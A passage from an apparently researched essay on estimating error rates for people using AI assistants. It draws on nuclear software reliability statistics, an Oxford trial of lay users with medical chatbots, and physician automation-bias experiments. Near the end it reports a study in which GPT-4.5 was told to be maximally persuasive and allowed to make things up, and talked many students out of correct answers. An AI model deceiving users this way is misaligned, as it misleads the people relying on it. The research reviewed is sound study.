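The 10,000 runs therefore support a bound of about 0.0003. A bound of 0.01 needs about 300 failure-free trials, and a bound of 0.000001 needs about three million. According to the regulator STUK, Finnish rules require a failure probability below 0.00001 per demand for reactor shutdown, which by the same formula needs about 300,000 failure-free trials. The NRC's 2011 draft arrived at a value of the same order of magnitude and judged it unlikely that any available method could confidently demonstrate one that low.

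Two papers from 1993 made it well known that testing cannot provide enough evidence for a very small failure probability, though neither treats such a probability as meaningless. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered requirements such as one failure in a billion hours, which is more than 100,000 years of testing. Littlewood and Strigini, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, showed that a record without failures is weak evidence of future reliability. If a tester starts with no opinion about a program's probability of failure per demand, and the program then survives n demands, its probability of surviving the next n is (n + 1) / (2n + 1), which is roughly an even chance.

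An HEP for a crew with an assistant is usually far above that range. A few dozen to a few hundred trials are enough to estimate values such as 0.05 or 0.3. A single failure would not make the test useless, since one failure in 300 trials still gives an upper bound of about 0.016. If sample size were the only difficulty, the assistant would be easier to test than the shutdown system.

### How plant models treat software now

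The NRC's licensing process for digital systems has relied on deterministic engineering criteria. These set requirements for how engineers design, check and test the system, without calculating a failure probability. A National Academies study described deterministic techniques for analysing safety and reliability as well accepted and applicable to digital systems. The failure probability is used in the probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), and working risk models have often handled it crudely. Some omit software failure, and others use a round figure such as 0.0001 per demand, with little justification except a rule against claiming anything lower.

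Idaho National Laboratory has developed more elaborate methods for plants converting to digital control, which Shorthill, Chen and colleagues (2024) describe in *An Integrated Framework for Risk Assessment of Safety-related Digital Instrumentation and Control*. In one of them, BAHAMAS, the analyst lists the software development tasks, assigns each an HEP, and accounts for how well reviewers checked the work. For the next step, the laboratory's documentation, *Software Failure Modes*, supplies conditional probabilities that a given type of defect leads to a given type of failure. The software's failure probability thus depends partly on the error probabilities of its programmers, so any doubts about HEPs also apply to it. Shorthill and colleagues present their analyses as demonstrations of the method that do not fully reflect any specific control system.

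BAHAMAS would not transfer easily to a language model. A programmer's slip in a shutdown system is a particular line of code that a reviewer could have caught, but there is usually no such line when a language model misdiagnoses an accident, because the behaviour comes from training on a vast amount of text. Shorthill and colleagues include a reliability analysis for control systems that use machine learning, with a check for drift in the incoming data, but their example predicts a fuel temperature from a short list of numerical plant measurements. Testing transfers best to an assistant, because the tester does not need to know why the software fails.

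### From plant signals to typed questions

Brookhaven could generate realistic inputs because physics determines what a pressure sensor reads during an accident. A PRA could likewise supply accident scenarios for testing an assistant, and a simulator could supply the alarms, but no physical model predicts what an operator will type. The only obvious source of realistic prompts is operators using the assistant during simulated accidents. The NRC's draft warns that even for ordinary software, test cases may not match real use.

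A wrong mix of questions can matter more than the number of trials. Suppose an assistant gets 1% of routine questions wrong and 20% of diagnoses with ambiguous alarms. If nine in ten test questions are routine and the rest are diagnoses, its error rate in the test is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.029. If seven in ten questions during a real accident are diagnoses, the rate is 0.3 × 0.01 + 0.7 × 0.20 = 0.143, nearly five times as high. Adding test questions in the original mix would reduce the uncertainty around 0.029 without moving the estimate toward 0.143. An analyst can avoid this error by testing each kind of accident separately, as Chu and colleagues recommend for protection systems, although the wording of the questions will still vary within each kind.

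Determinism is a smaller problem for language models than it was for older software, because a language model can give different replies to the same question. F(x) then becomes a fraction between 0 and 1, and the formula for p still applies.

Idaho National Laboratory's experiments with its own assistant, built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, illustrate how wording affects the reply. In *Role of Uncertainty Quantification in the Explainability of Large Language Models*, Lybeck, Yadav and colleagues (2025) asked it for the stiffness of Inconel 690, an alloy used in reactors, in three different wordings. It gave 211, 207 and 208 gigapascals, all acceptable at room temperature. None of the replies mentioned temperature, although stiffness can fall to 125.5 gigapascals when the metal is hot. The assistant correctly named temperature only when the team asked what most affects the value, and an operator in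 an unfamiliar accident may not know to ask that.

Agreement between replies is also weak evidence that they are complete. Lybeck and colleagues asked three times how stress affects the time operators take, and each time the assistant answered that stress slows them down. It left out that some kinds of acute stress speed people up and cause more mistakes.

Scoring the replies is harder than scoring a shutdown system, which either sends its signal or does not. In the Inconel test, a standard measure of word overlap rated two replies 95% similar when they differed only in the number. Such an automatic scorer could pass a reply with a badly wrong figure, so experts would have to read many of the answers, which they could do for 300 consultations but not for three million.

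The 3/n bound also assumes independent trials. As Ladkin explains in an introduction to the statistics, the binomial distribution applies when the outcome of one event does not depend on earlier outcomes. Messages within one conversation are not independent, because the model's later replies build on its earlier ones. Lybeck and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their own test, where they put all the versions of a question to the assistant in the same conversation. So n should count whole consultations, each started in a new conversation.

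Even fresh consultations are not fully independent if many of them concern the same accident. Suppose a team tests 30 accidents with ten wordings each, and results for the same accident have a correlation of 0.5. A standard correction divides the 300 trials by 1 + 9 × 0.5, leaving the equivalent of about 55 independent trials. With no failures, the upper bound on the failure probability is then about 0.055 instead of 0.01. The team would have to assume the correlation, because it could not estimate it from a record without failures.

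### When the supplier changes the model

Test results apply only to the version tested. If the supplier releases a new model, or someone edits the standing instructions that the assistant receives before each conversation, F changes in ways that nobody can predict from the edit, so strictly n goes back to zero.

Even if most updates change little, a small doubt about one update can greatly raise the estimated failure probability. Suppose tests have established a failure probability of 0.01 for the old version, and the plant's engineers are 90% sure that the update made no relevant difference. If they assume that the new version would otherwise always fail, its failure probability is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.109. If they assume that it would otherwise fail three times in ten, the result is 0.039. In both cases most of the total comes from doubt about the update, which further tests of the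 old version would not reduce.

The plant could instead freeze the version and retest whenever it decides to change. This is practical if the plant controls the software, for instance by running the model on its own computers, but the plant then keeps the old version's faults while better models become available. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Nuclear Evaluation (GAINE)* (Boring, Spielman and colleagues, 2026) presents an Idaho National Laboratory framework for organising such checks. It covers a language model's data, development, deployment and later monitoring. At each stage, paired automated and human checks assess whether developers built the model correctly, whether it works as intended and how it compares with other versions. For a system in service, the checks include automated requalification tests, continuous monitoring, periodic audits of how people use it and comparison with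 past performance to detect drift.

GAINE is a guide to which kinds of evaluation a developer needs and when. It does not yet specify measures, pass marks or numbers of trials, and it does not produce a failure probability. It also allows lighter checks when a well-tested model receives a minor update. This is reasonable given the cost of testing, but a light check can miss a good deal. Suppose the plant retests with 50 consultations. The chance of seeing at least one failure is 92% if the failure probability has risen from 0.01 to 0.05, but it is still 39% if the probability has stayed at 0.01, so a single failure would not show whether anything had changed. If there were no failures, the 50 trials alone would support an upper bound of only about 0.06 on the failure probability.

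Monitoring in service has a different weakness, because accidents are rare and nearly all the questions it records will be routine. A good record of answering questions about pump specifications is weak evidence that a model will give good advice about ambiguous alarms.

Operators can also change while the software stays frozen, so the analogy with a shutdown system fails here. A falling pressure does not depend on what the protection software did last month, but operators choose their next question in light of the last answer. Over the months, they also learn what to ask and how far to trust the replies. Q then depends partly on the assistant, and a new version can change the questions as well as the answers. Boring and colleagues cite research suggesting that failures of an automated system can lead to lasting distrust. They also report that good scores on automated tests of a smaller nuclear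 language model did not always go with good results in human use.

The crew's failure probability, h, can change substantially even if the assistant never changes. In the earlier example, h was 0.03 because the assistant was wrong 6% of the time and crews acted on half of its wrong answers. If a year of good answers leads crews to act on nine in ten of the wrong ones, h rises to 0.054. Testing the software alone would not detect this change, so the plant would have to repeat its trials with crews. h is still meaningful, but any measured value stays current for a limited time. Relying on crew trials also makes the evidence much harder to collect, since an automated rig can run 10,000 cases on a control system, while the Halden study had fourteen crews.

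## The Oxford trial of free conversation with medical chatbots

Researchers can recruit many more members of the public than reactor crews. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, published by Bean, Payne and colleagues in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026, reports a trial in which 1,298 UK adults read descriptions of an illness and said what they would do about it. A randomly chosen 997 of them could consult a chatbot, wording their questions as they liked and sending as many messages as they wanted. Both sides of the dispute over error probabilities can draw on the results.

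### Ten illnesses and two questions

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about common conditions, ranging from a cold and hay fever to a blood clot in the lung. In one, a 20-year-old student develops a severe headache while at the cinema with friends. Each scenario also included irrelevant facts about the patient's life and medical history, so participants had to work out what mattered.

Participants chose the service they needed on a five-point scale, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance. The three doctors had revised each scenario until they agreed on the right choice. Participants also named the medical conditions behind their choice. Four other doctors, who had not seen the intended answers, listed the plausible conditions for each scenario. A participant was right if any condition they named was on the combined list, even if they also named wrong ones.

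Participants in the chatbot groups used OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+, which also searches the web. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or the National Health Service website. Most people did two scenarios, and the researchers collected 600 answers per group between August and October 2024. They also gave each model the full text of the scenarios, with no user involved, and collected 600 replies to each question.

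| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ | Control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% | – |
| Model mentioned a relevant condition to the user | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% | – |
| Relevant conditions per final answer from a participant (95% interval) | 0.42–0.54 | 0.39–0.50 | 0.34–0.43 | 0.55–0.67 |
| Model alone chose the right course of action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% | – |

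On their own, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average. People using them named one in fewer than 34.5% of cases, or at most about 207 of the 600 answers for each model. The control group managed 47%, according to heise's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement?*, so people were worse at naming relevant conditions with the chatbots than with a search engine.

The gap was smaller for the course of action, which is closer to what a risk model needs. The models alone were right in 56.3% of cases and their users in fewer than 44.2%, about the same as the control group. With Llama 3, the difference between the model and its users was not statistically significant. The scoring was strict, since choosing urgent primary care when the doctors had chosen the emergency department counted as an error, just as staying at home did. Kopka, von Kalckreuth and Feufel (2025), in *Accuracy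 of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople*, reviewed earlier tests of such decisions and found accuracies of 57.8% to 76.0% for language models and 47.3% to 62.4% for lay people. The Oxford results fall just below both ranges, so the scenarios were probably harder or the scoring stricter than usual.

### Where the right answer got lost

A relevant condition came up in about 69% of conversations, averaged over the three models. About 26 percentage points of accuracy were therefore lost before the chatbot suggested a relevant condition, and at least 34 more were lost between its suggestion and the participant's final answer. Even if every correct answer came from the chatbot, at most about half of the participants who saw a relevant condition named one.

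To find out why, Bean and colleagues read 30 transcripts, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the opening message contained only part of the information needed, and in 7 of those 16 the user mentioned more symptoms later. One participant with the gallstones scenario never told Command R+ where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. With only 30 transcripts, the true rate of incomplete opening messages could plausibly be between roughly 35% and 70%.

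Small omissions could greatly change the advice. Two participants described the same bleed around the brain to GPT-4o, and both mentioned a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. Only one added that the headache had come on suddenly, and GPT-4o correctly recommended emergency care to that person. It recommended that the other lie down in a dark room. The omission resembles the missing pressure reading in the control-room example, although a doctor would have asked how the headache began.

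The models also made mistakes that had little to do with missing facts. In two conversations, the model made a correct suggestion, then added wrong ones after the user gave more detail. In two others, it focused on an incidental term, such as "Saudi Arabia". In one conversation, the model gave both a partial American phone number and the Australian emergency number.

Participants then had to choose among the suggestions. The chatbots mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants named an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct, so they did only slightly better than if they had picked from the chatbot's list at random. One person explained a choice by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident". Another apparently held back a symptom to test the chatbot's suggestions against it later, and a third noticed that Llama 3 had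 misread the symptoms of a kidney stone and steered it to the right conclusion. An error probability for a person and chatbot together has to account for such corrections as well as for the mistakes.

Part of the drop from 95% to 69% may have occurred because the researchers asked each model directly for the relevant conditions, while a participant might only have asked whether to rest.

### What the model's own score could not predict

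Task-based quantification would divide the consultation into three steps: the user describes the symptoms, the model identifies the illness, and the user accepts the answer. Before the trial an analyst would have had a measured value only for the middle step, 0.949. For the two human steps the analyst might have borrowed 0.00184, the Korean figure for getting a request to somebody outside the control room wrong. The predicted failure probability would then have been

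1 − 0.949 × (1 − 0.00184)² ≈ 0.05,

and the observed one was at least 0.65. The comparison is unfair to the Korean figure, which describes trained operators doing something simpler, but no table has an entry for lay people describing a headache.

Once the results are known, an analyst can choose step probabilities that reproduce them. A relevant condition comes up in the conversation with probability 0.69, the participant carries it into the final answer with probability 0.5, and the product is about 0.34. But these factors come from the trial they are supposed to explain, and there is little reason to expect them to hold for another chatbot. Llama 3 did best when tested alone, Command R+ most often mentioned a relevant condition to its users, and GPT-4o's users named the most relevant conditions. The differences in the last two measures are small enough to be partly due to chance. Still,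 the best score when tested alone would not have been a good reason to expect the best results from an assistant's users. The steps are also not independent of each other.

Exam questions did not predict the results either. Bean and colleagues tested the models on 236 questions about the same illnesses from MedQA, a standard set of medical licensing questions. The models' scores were largely uncorrelated with how well people did when using the models. In several combinations of model and scenario, the model scored above 80% on the exam questions, but fewer than 20% of its users answered correctly.

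The researchers then replaced the participants with GPT-4o, instructed to play a patient with no medical knowledge. Across 300 simulated conversations, these patients chose the right course of action 57.3% of the time and named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, much better than real people. They were also far too uniform. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, all ten simulated patients chose the right course of action or all ten chose a wrong one. Where simulated patients did 10 points better at choosing a course of action, real participants did only 2 to 3 points better, and for naming conditions the researchers found no relationship. With ten scenarios per model, they could have missed a modest one. Even so, these results are discouraging for anyone hoping to test a control-room assistant on thousands of simulated operators, as Brookhaven tested its control system on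 simulated pressures and temperatures.

### Counting whole conversations

The researchers could still count failures. Across all four groups, participants chose the right course of action 43.0% of the time, give or take 2 points, so the failure probability was about 0.57. In the University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice*, senior author Adam Mahdi compares such testing to clinical trials of new medicines. The comparison helps the case that the number is meaningful. Researchers in a drug trial count how many patients recover without first assigning a probability to each chemical step in the body. The Oxford researchers similarly treated the whole conversation as one unit, recording which service each person chose for a given scenario and averaging over differences in the dialogue.

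A frequency of this kind meets the three requirements for a meaningful error probability: the doctors had already decided the right answers, the class of occasions was explicit, and the results could have been different. It also doesn't require anyone to judge the dialogue itself, which can be difficult. In *How sensitive do we want AI to be?* (2026), two expert raters assessed the communication in twelve of the Oxford conversations. When one model failed to reply, one rater attributed it to a technical fault and the other considered it "hostile".

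The control group makes the result more useful because it shows how often people fail without the assistant. When people chose a course of action, the chatbots changed how they reached a decision but did not measurably change how often they got it wrong. An analyst who already had an error probability for this task could have kept it. However, the trial may have been too small to detect an effect of five or six percentage points in either direction, and the averages might be similar even if a chatbot corrected some mistakes and caused others.

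The average of 0.57 gives the ten scenarios about equal weight, because the researchers assigned them at random. A brain haemorrhage counted about as much as a cold, although colds are far more common, so the average is not the failure rate of real medical consultations. A risk model needs a separate rate for each combination of model and scenario, and these rates are less certain. Each is based on about 60 conversations, which gives a margin of error of up to 13 percentage points either way.

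The participants also did not have the illness in question and were paid £2.25 for an online task. Real patients would care more about the answer, but they would be in pain or frightened and would not have their symptoms written out in front of them. It is hard to say whether they would do better or worse overall.

### Newer models and the missing replication

All three models are now well out of date. Bean and colleagues describe their results as a lower bound on performance, but say it is unclear whether better models would help real users or only widen the gap between the model alone and the model with a user. Experiments on other tasks give some reason to expect a gap. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarises a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, mostly with older systems, in which people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The loss was largest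 where the AI alone did better than the person alone. People working with AI generally did better than people working without it, so it is somewhat unusual that the Oxford participants who used chatbots did no better than the control group.

The closest thing to a replication is a Chinese trial with 6,360 lay participants. According to Huazhong University of Science and Technology's *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, each participant read one of 48 scenarios, gave a first answer unaided, then consulted either a DeepSeek model (v3 or r1) or a search engine and answered again. Comparing the two answers can show how often advice turns a right answer into a wrong one, which the Oxford design can't. The trial finished in July 2025, but its results do not yet appear to be public. It excluded anyone who finished in under six minutes with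 the chatbot or three minutes with the search engine, so its error rates will reflect only slower participants. The different cut-offs could also bias the comparison between the groups.

Other recent work covers parts of the gap, and the most encouraging evidence concerns symptoms that users leave out. In *SymptomAI*, Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit app users, who described their own symptoms, to five versions of an assistant built on Google's Gemini. One version let the user lead the conversation, and the other four asked follow-up questions before settling on a diagnosis. Those four were on average about 28% more accurate, judged against diagnoses that some participants had received from a clinician. Asking such questions probably addresses much of the problem of missing symptoms. But the researchers scored the assistant's list of five possible diagnoses,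 not the user's decision.

Recent chatbots do not always conduct such an interview by default. Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, sent four scripted complaints to models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in July 2026. In 9 of the 12 combinations, the first reply gave home-care advice before the patient had answered any questions. When the models were given a short standing instruction to ask first, none of the first replies did this. Even then, only one of the three models asked the vomiting patient about chronic illness or medication, which would have revealed the patient's diabetes. An error rate for a chatbot's users may therefore depend on a short instruction they never see.

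Models also still give inconsistent replies. HealthCapital's *Too Cautious for the Healthcare System* reports that when GPT-5 was given the same case several times, its advice was sometimes right and sometimes wrong in 42% of cases. Even when a model is tested alone, its accuracy depends on how researchers ask. In *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026) tested five newer models with exam-style questions and with messages like those a patient would write, and attributed the failures mainly to the exam format. The Oxford figure of 56.3% also came from a multiple-choice question, so the models might have done better or worse if they had answered freely.

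There is much less new evidence on what people do with the advice once they have it. In *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation*, Tan, Thompson and colleagues (2026) had 802 adults use a chatbot before seeing a doctor, and measured conversation quality and user satisfaction. The clinicians' ratings and the participants' own were not significantly correlated, so satisfaction is a poor substitute for a count of correct decisions. Similarly, in the Oxford trial, GPT-4o's users were more willing than the control group to recommend chatbots for medical purposes, despite doing no better. Assistants that ask good questions have probably narrowed the first part of the gap, but it is unknown whether users now make better decisions.

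### From patients to trained operators

Nobody should enter 0.57 in a nuclear risk model, because a licensed operator knows far better than a lay patient which facts matter, can check a suggestion against the instruments, and has colleagues in the room. The Oxford method would transfer more easily than the number. Researchers could simulate accidents, let some crews use the assistant freely, give a control group no assistant, and count the crews that take the right action in time.

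Trials with medical students, who have some relevant training, provide mixed evidence on how much training helps. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, 68 students diagnosed written cases, half of them with a language model. Students with the model ranked the correct diagnosis first in 77.5% of cases, compared with 32.4% for the others. In one case, a rare inflammation of the blood vessels, 85.3% of the students with the model were right, compared with none of those without it.

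A pilot trial with teams, a setting closer to a control room, had less favourable results. According to *Integrating Large Language Models Into Trauma Education for Medical Students*, free access to a language model did not make teams faster or more accurate in simulated emergencies. Teams with the model talked to each other less and often left the decision to it. In 3 of the 18 scenarios, every team with the model chose the wrong answer, while teams without it gave varied answers and generally did better. This suggests that errors could be dependent across crews using the same assistant.

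The Oxford trial cannot provide an unconfounded error rate for people who receive wrong advice, because the chatbots' mistakes were not spread at random over the conversations. Mistakes may have been more common when the case was difficult or the user's description was vague, which would also make the user more likely to fail. To separate the effect of the advice from the difficulty of the case, researchers have to decide in advance who will see a wrong answer, as some have done in trials with physicians.

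## Physicians given wrong answers: error rates that depend on how the answer looks

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan in 2025. The 44 physicians had all taken a 20-hour course on using AI, which included how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. Half of them received the recommendations unaltered, while for the other half the researchers inserted errors into three of the six.

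Physicians who did not know which group an answer came from scored it on a rubric covering the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. The average score was 84.9% with sound recommendations and 73.3% with flawed ones, an adjusted difference of 14 points (95% interval 8.3 to 19.7). The rubric gives partial credit, so subtracting a score from 100% does not give an error probability. The share of cases with a wrong first-choice diagnosis comes closer to one, at 9.5% in the group given sound recommendations and 23.9% in the group given flawed ones.

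The 23.9% error rate combines cases that came with wrong advice and an equal number that came with sound advice. If the group did as well as the controls on the cases with sound advice, its first choice was wrong in about 38% of the cases with inserted errors. The rate was probably higher still among physicians who read the wrong advice, because only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT at all, according to NEJM Clinician.

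The trial is good evidence that wrong advice causes errors, even among trained physicians who are free to ignore it. The size of the effect depends on how convincing the inserted errors were, and a real model's mistakes may be easier or harder to spot.

### Forty-six physicians and an assistant with citations

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, used mistakes that a model made by itself and recorded each physician's answer before and after the advice. Their assistant, CORA, searches dermatology guidelines and a textbook, then answers a question and cites the passages it used. It was built on Llama-4 Scout, a language model that a clinic could run on its own computers and keep at a fixed version.

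The 46 participants worked in dermatology in 21 countries, and 20 of them had at least ten years' experience after residency. Each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, choosing an answer alone before seeing CORA's answer and the passages it cited. They rated whether each passage contained enough information to support CORA's answer, then kept or changed their own. They were not told which answers were right.

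The physicians could not ask CORA anything, and everyone who got a given question saw the same answer. They therefore could not lose information by describing symptoms poorly, as people in the Oxford trial did. The experiment tests only the last step of a consultation, in which a person decides what to do with the answer on the screen. It cannot show how often free conversation would have produced that answer.

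Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% over the 736 decisions, as the physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. Of the 46 physicians, 37 improved and one got worse. The study had no comparison group that reconsidered its answers without CORA, so some of the gain may have come from simply thinking again.

The table splits the decisions into four groups by whether the physician's initial answer and the model's answer were correct. Chanda and colleagues give the counts for the two groups in which only one of the answers was correct, and the other two counts follow by subtraction.

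| Physician's first answer | CORA's answer | Decisions | Final answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 473 | 6 |
| Right | Wrong | 48 | 17 |
| Wrong | Right | 171 | 61 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 44 | 44 |
| All | | 736 | 128 |

### Seventeen of forty-eight

In 48 decisions, the physician was initially right and CORA was wrong. The physician gave up the right answer in 17 of these (35.4%). This is a conditional error rate for physicians who would have been right without the advice.

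Wrong advice cannot explain the other 6 of the 23 abandoned answers, because CORA had agreed with the physician. Second thoughts or slips could explain them. Such cases are more common in some studies. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians changed 46 correct diagnoses to wrong ones after seeing an AI's recommendation, but the AI had agreed with their first diagnosis in 33 of those cases. Only the other 13 changes could have resulted from wrong advice, so attributing all 46 to it would overstate its effect more than threefold.

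The choice of denominator matters even more. The 23 abandoned answers are 4.4% of the 521 that were right at first, below the 6% to 11% that Stein cites from earlier trials of clinical decision aids for the same kind of reversal. But such a rate falls whenever the aid makes fewer mistakes, even if people follow each mistake just as readily. Dividing 17 by 48 removes most of that effect.

A risk model needs yet another rate, since it has to include people who would have been wrong anyway. CORA was wrong in 92 decisions, and the final answer was wrong in 61 of those, or 66%:

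44/92 + (48/92) × (17/48) = 61/92 ≈ 0.66.

The first term is the 48% who were wrong before they saw the advice, all of whom stayed wrong after seeing it. An analyst who used 0.354 as the error rate given wrong advice would be assuming that everyone starts out right. The 0.66 rate includes the 44 errors that physicians had already made, so attributing all of it to the assistant would mean blaming the assistant for those errors too, although better advice might have corrected many of them.

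Physicians and CORA also tended to be wrong on the same questions. Physicians were wrong at first 48% of the time when CORA was wrong, but only 27% of the time when it was right, presumably because some questions are hard for everybody. Both were wrong in 6.0% of decisions, compared with the roughly 3.6% expected if their errors had been independent. A person checking an assistant is therefore a weaker safeguard than their average accuracy suggests, because they are more likely to be wrong when the assistant is wrong.

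More than half of the 128 final errors happened when CORA was right, mostly because physicians stuck with a wrong answer of their own. The overall error probability has two parts:

h = 0.125 × 0.66 + 0.875 × 0.104 ≈ 0.17,

where 0.125 is the share of decisions in which CORA was wrong and 0.104 is the error rate when it was right. The earlier control-room example, in which crews made no mistakes except following bad advice, leaves out the second part. In this experiment it was slightly the larger of the two.

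### When the citations seem to fit

The 35.4% figure combines two very different rates, one for wrong answers that looked well supported and one for wrong answers that did not. Chanda and colleagues counted an answer as supported if the physician judged that at least one cited passage supported it.

| CORA's wrong answer | Right answers abandoned | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seemed supported | 15 of 23 | 65.2% | 47.4–82.8% |
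| Did not seem supported | 2 of 25 | 8.0% | 0–20.8% |
| Both together | 17 of 48 | 35.4% | 21.6–49.0% |

The intervals are wide, but they should probably be wider. The researchers calculated them by resampling physicians, but three or more physicians could see the same misleading answer, so one very persuasive passage could account for several of the 15. Even so, chance is unlikely to explain a gap of 57 points.

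No passage could have proved a wrong answer. Chanda and colleagues think that physicians took passages about the right disease or the right drug as proof of a claim that the passages did not contain. The physicians were relying on a useful cue, though it failed in a minority of cases. Three physicians rated each of 192 questions, and CORA was right 92.9% of the time where most of them saw support, compared with 65.8% where they did not. Physicians who had started out wrong also adopted CORA's right answer more often when it seemed supported (76.9% of cases) than when it did not (34.0%).

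The researchers did not randomize whether the passages supported CORA's answer, which considerably weakens the causal claim. Physicians rated the passages after seeing that answer and just before making their final choice. Those who already doubted their own answer may have been readier to see support for the alternative, and after ticking "supports" they may have felt bound to follow it. In either case the rating would partly reflect a change of mind already under way. Chanda and colleagues asked participants to judge support separately from whether they believed the answer, but participants may not have done so. The researchers propose a better experiment that would pair right and wrong answers with passages that support them, contradict them or merely concern the same topic.

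*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment that randomised whether answers came with sources, but not how well the sources fitted the answers. It gave 308 American adults answers to factual questions, and half of the answers were wrong. When a wrong answer came without an explanation, 78.2% of people agreed with it if it had no sources and 68.2% if it had three links. The linked pages were mostly accurate, so they tended to contradict the wrong answers. Among people who saw links with a wrong answer, 37.0% of those who clicked a link got the question right, compared with 24.2% of those who did not.

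The two results are compatible if the effect of citations depends on what readers conclude from the sources. Citations can help readers catch a wrong answer when the sources plainly contradict it, but can make readers more likely to accept it when the sources seem to support it. An analyst who recorded only whether an assistant shows citations would therefore be using the wrong condition.

In the same experiment, people also agreed more often with wrong answers whose explanations were consistent (83.3%) than with those whose explanations contradicted themselves (69.7%). One of the inconsistent answers was that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but the population figures in its explanation put the share at about half. The researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong without help, so many participants who agreed with a wrong answer might have given it anyway.

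### A rate that moves with the mix

If s is the share of wrong answers that seem supported, the rate at which physicians abandon a right answer is

r = 0.652s + 0.08(1 − s).

In the experiment, s was 23/48, or 0.48, which gives back the r of 0.354. With no change in how physicians behaved, r would be about 0.54 if four in five wrong answers seemed supported, and about 0.19 if only one in five did.

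Because the samples are small, sampling error in the two rates alone leaves r anywhere from roughly 0.4 to 0.7 at s = 0.8. The formula also assumes that the two rates stay fixed as s changes, but they may not if perceived support partly reflected a difficult question or a hesitant physician.

There is little evidence about s outside this experiment. In it, the majority ratings for the 192 questions imply that 11 of CORA's 24 wrong answers (0.46) seemed supported, close to the 0.48 found among individual decisions. In everyday use, answers often refer to evidence without showing it. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) examined 368,644 real chatbot answers to which users had replied. It found that 31.9% invoked research, experts or another outside authority, but only 1.33% included a web address. These figures include right answers and do not measure whether users felt convinced,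 so neither is an estimate of s.

An upgrade to the assistant could raise s. A better search tool would probably reduce the number of wrong answers, but the remaining ones might come with more relevant passages and look more convincing. If the assistant's error rate halved while s rose from 0.48 to 0.8, physicians would abandon right answers about three quarters as often as before, not half as often as the change in accuracy alone would imply. This assumes that their initial answers were right equally often before and after the upgrade.

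### An unstable number or a missing condition

A sceptic can fairly argue that 35.4% is not a stable rate, because it averages over a mixture that the researchers did not choose, and a new version of the software could change it. The opposite reading is that Chanda and colleagues have found a condition that affects the error rate, and that an analyst should replace the single rate with two rates and an estimate of s.

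Human reliability analysis has always relied on such conditions. For the leaking relief valve at Halden, an analyst has to specify whether the indicator was right before giving a failure rate.

Perceived support is harder to specify than an indicator because it depends on the reader. A panel could read a sample of an assistant's wrong answers in advance and rate how well supported each one seems. The dermatologists agreed moderately to strongly on whether an answer had support, but less on individual passages, so these ratings would be usable but noisy.

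Other conditions, such as experience, also change the error rate, and this is the larger difficulty. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced readers got 80% of the mammograms wrong, and very experienced readers got 55% wrong. Otherwise, all groups had error rates of about 20%.

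How a system is described to people also affects how often they make errors. In an image-sorting task in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, participants told that the AI was 20% wrong made errors on 13% of the images where its bad advice mattered most. The error rate was 20% for those told, equivalently, that it was 80% correct, and 29% for those told nothing.

Conversation may have a larger effect than either. According to *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, most randomised evidence on diagnostic support comes from static written cases or structured tasks. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) directly compared one-line advice with conversation, using reasoning questions and 420 psychology students. In the decisive round, each student got wrong advice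 on a question they had answered correctly and with great confidence. A single line stating the wrong answer changed the minds of 17%, while a conversation of up to five minutes changed the minds of 42%.

The researchers had told the model, GPT-4.5, to be as persuasive as possible and allowed it to make things up, so 42% is too high for an assistant that is merely mistaken. The one-line message also gave no reasons or citations, unlike CORA's answers. The comparison still suggests that a rate measured with a displayed answer could be too low for free dialogue. The rate also depends on the students' confidence. In two earlier experiments, whose last round used a question the students had been unsure about, the assistant persuaded them 79% and 89% of the time.

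Analysts can't replace these measurements by asking people how they would respond. Stein describes simulator studies in which pilots shut down an engine because of a false automated alert after saying they would not. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a preliminary experiment mostly with nurses, participants trusted incorrect recommendations less on average than correct ones but still accepted half of the incorrect ones. The same article contrasts this with a 2025 study of 223 dermatologists, who relied little on AI advice overall. Expert judgment about how often crews would follow a bad answer is therefore weak evidence unless the expert has watched crews do it.

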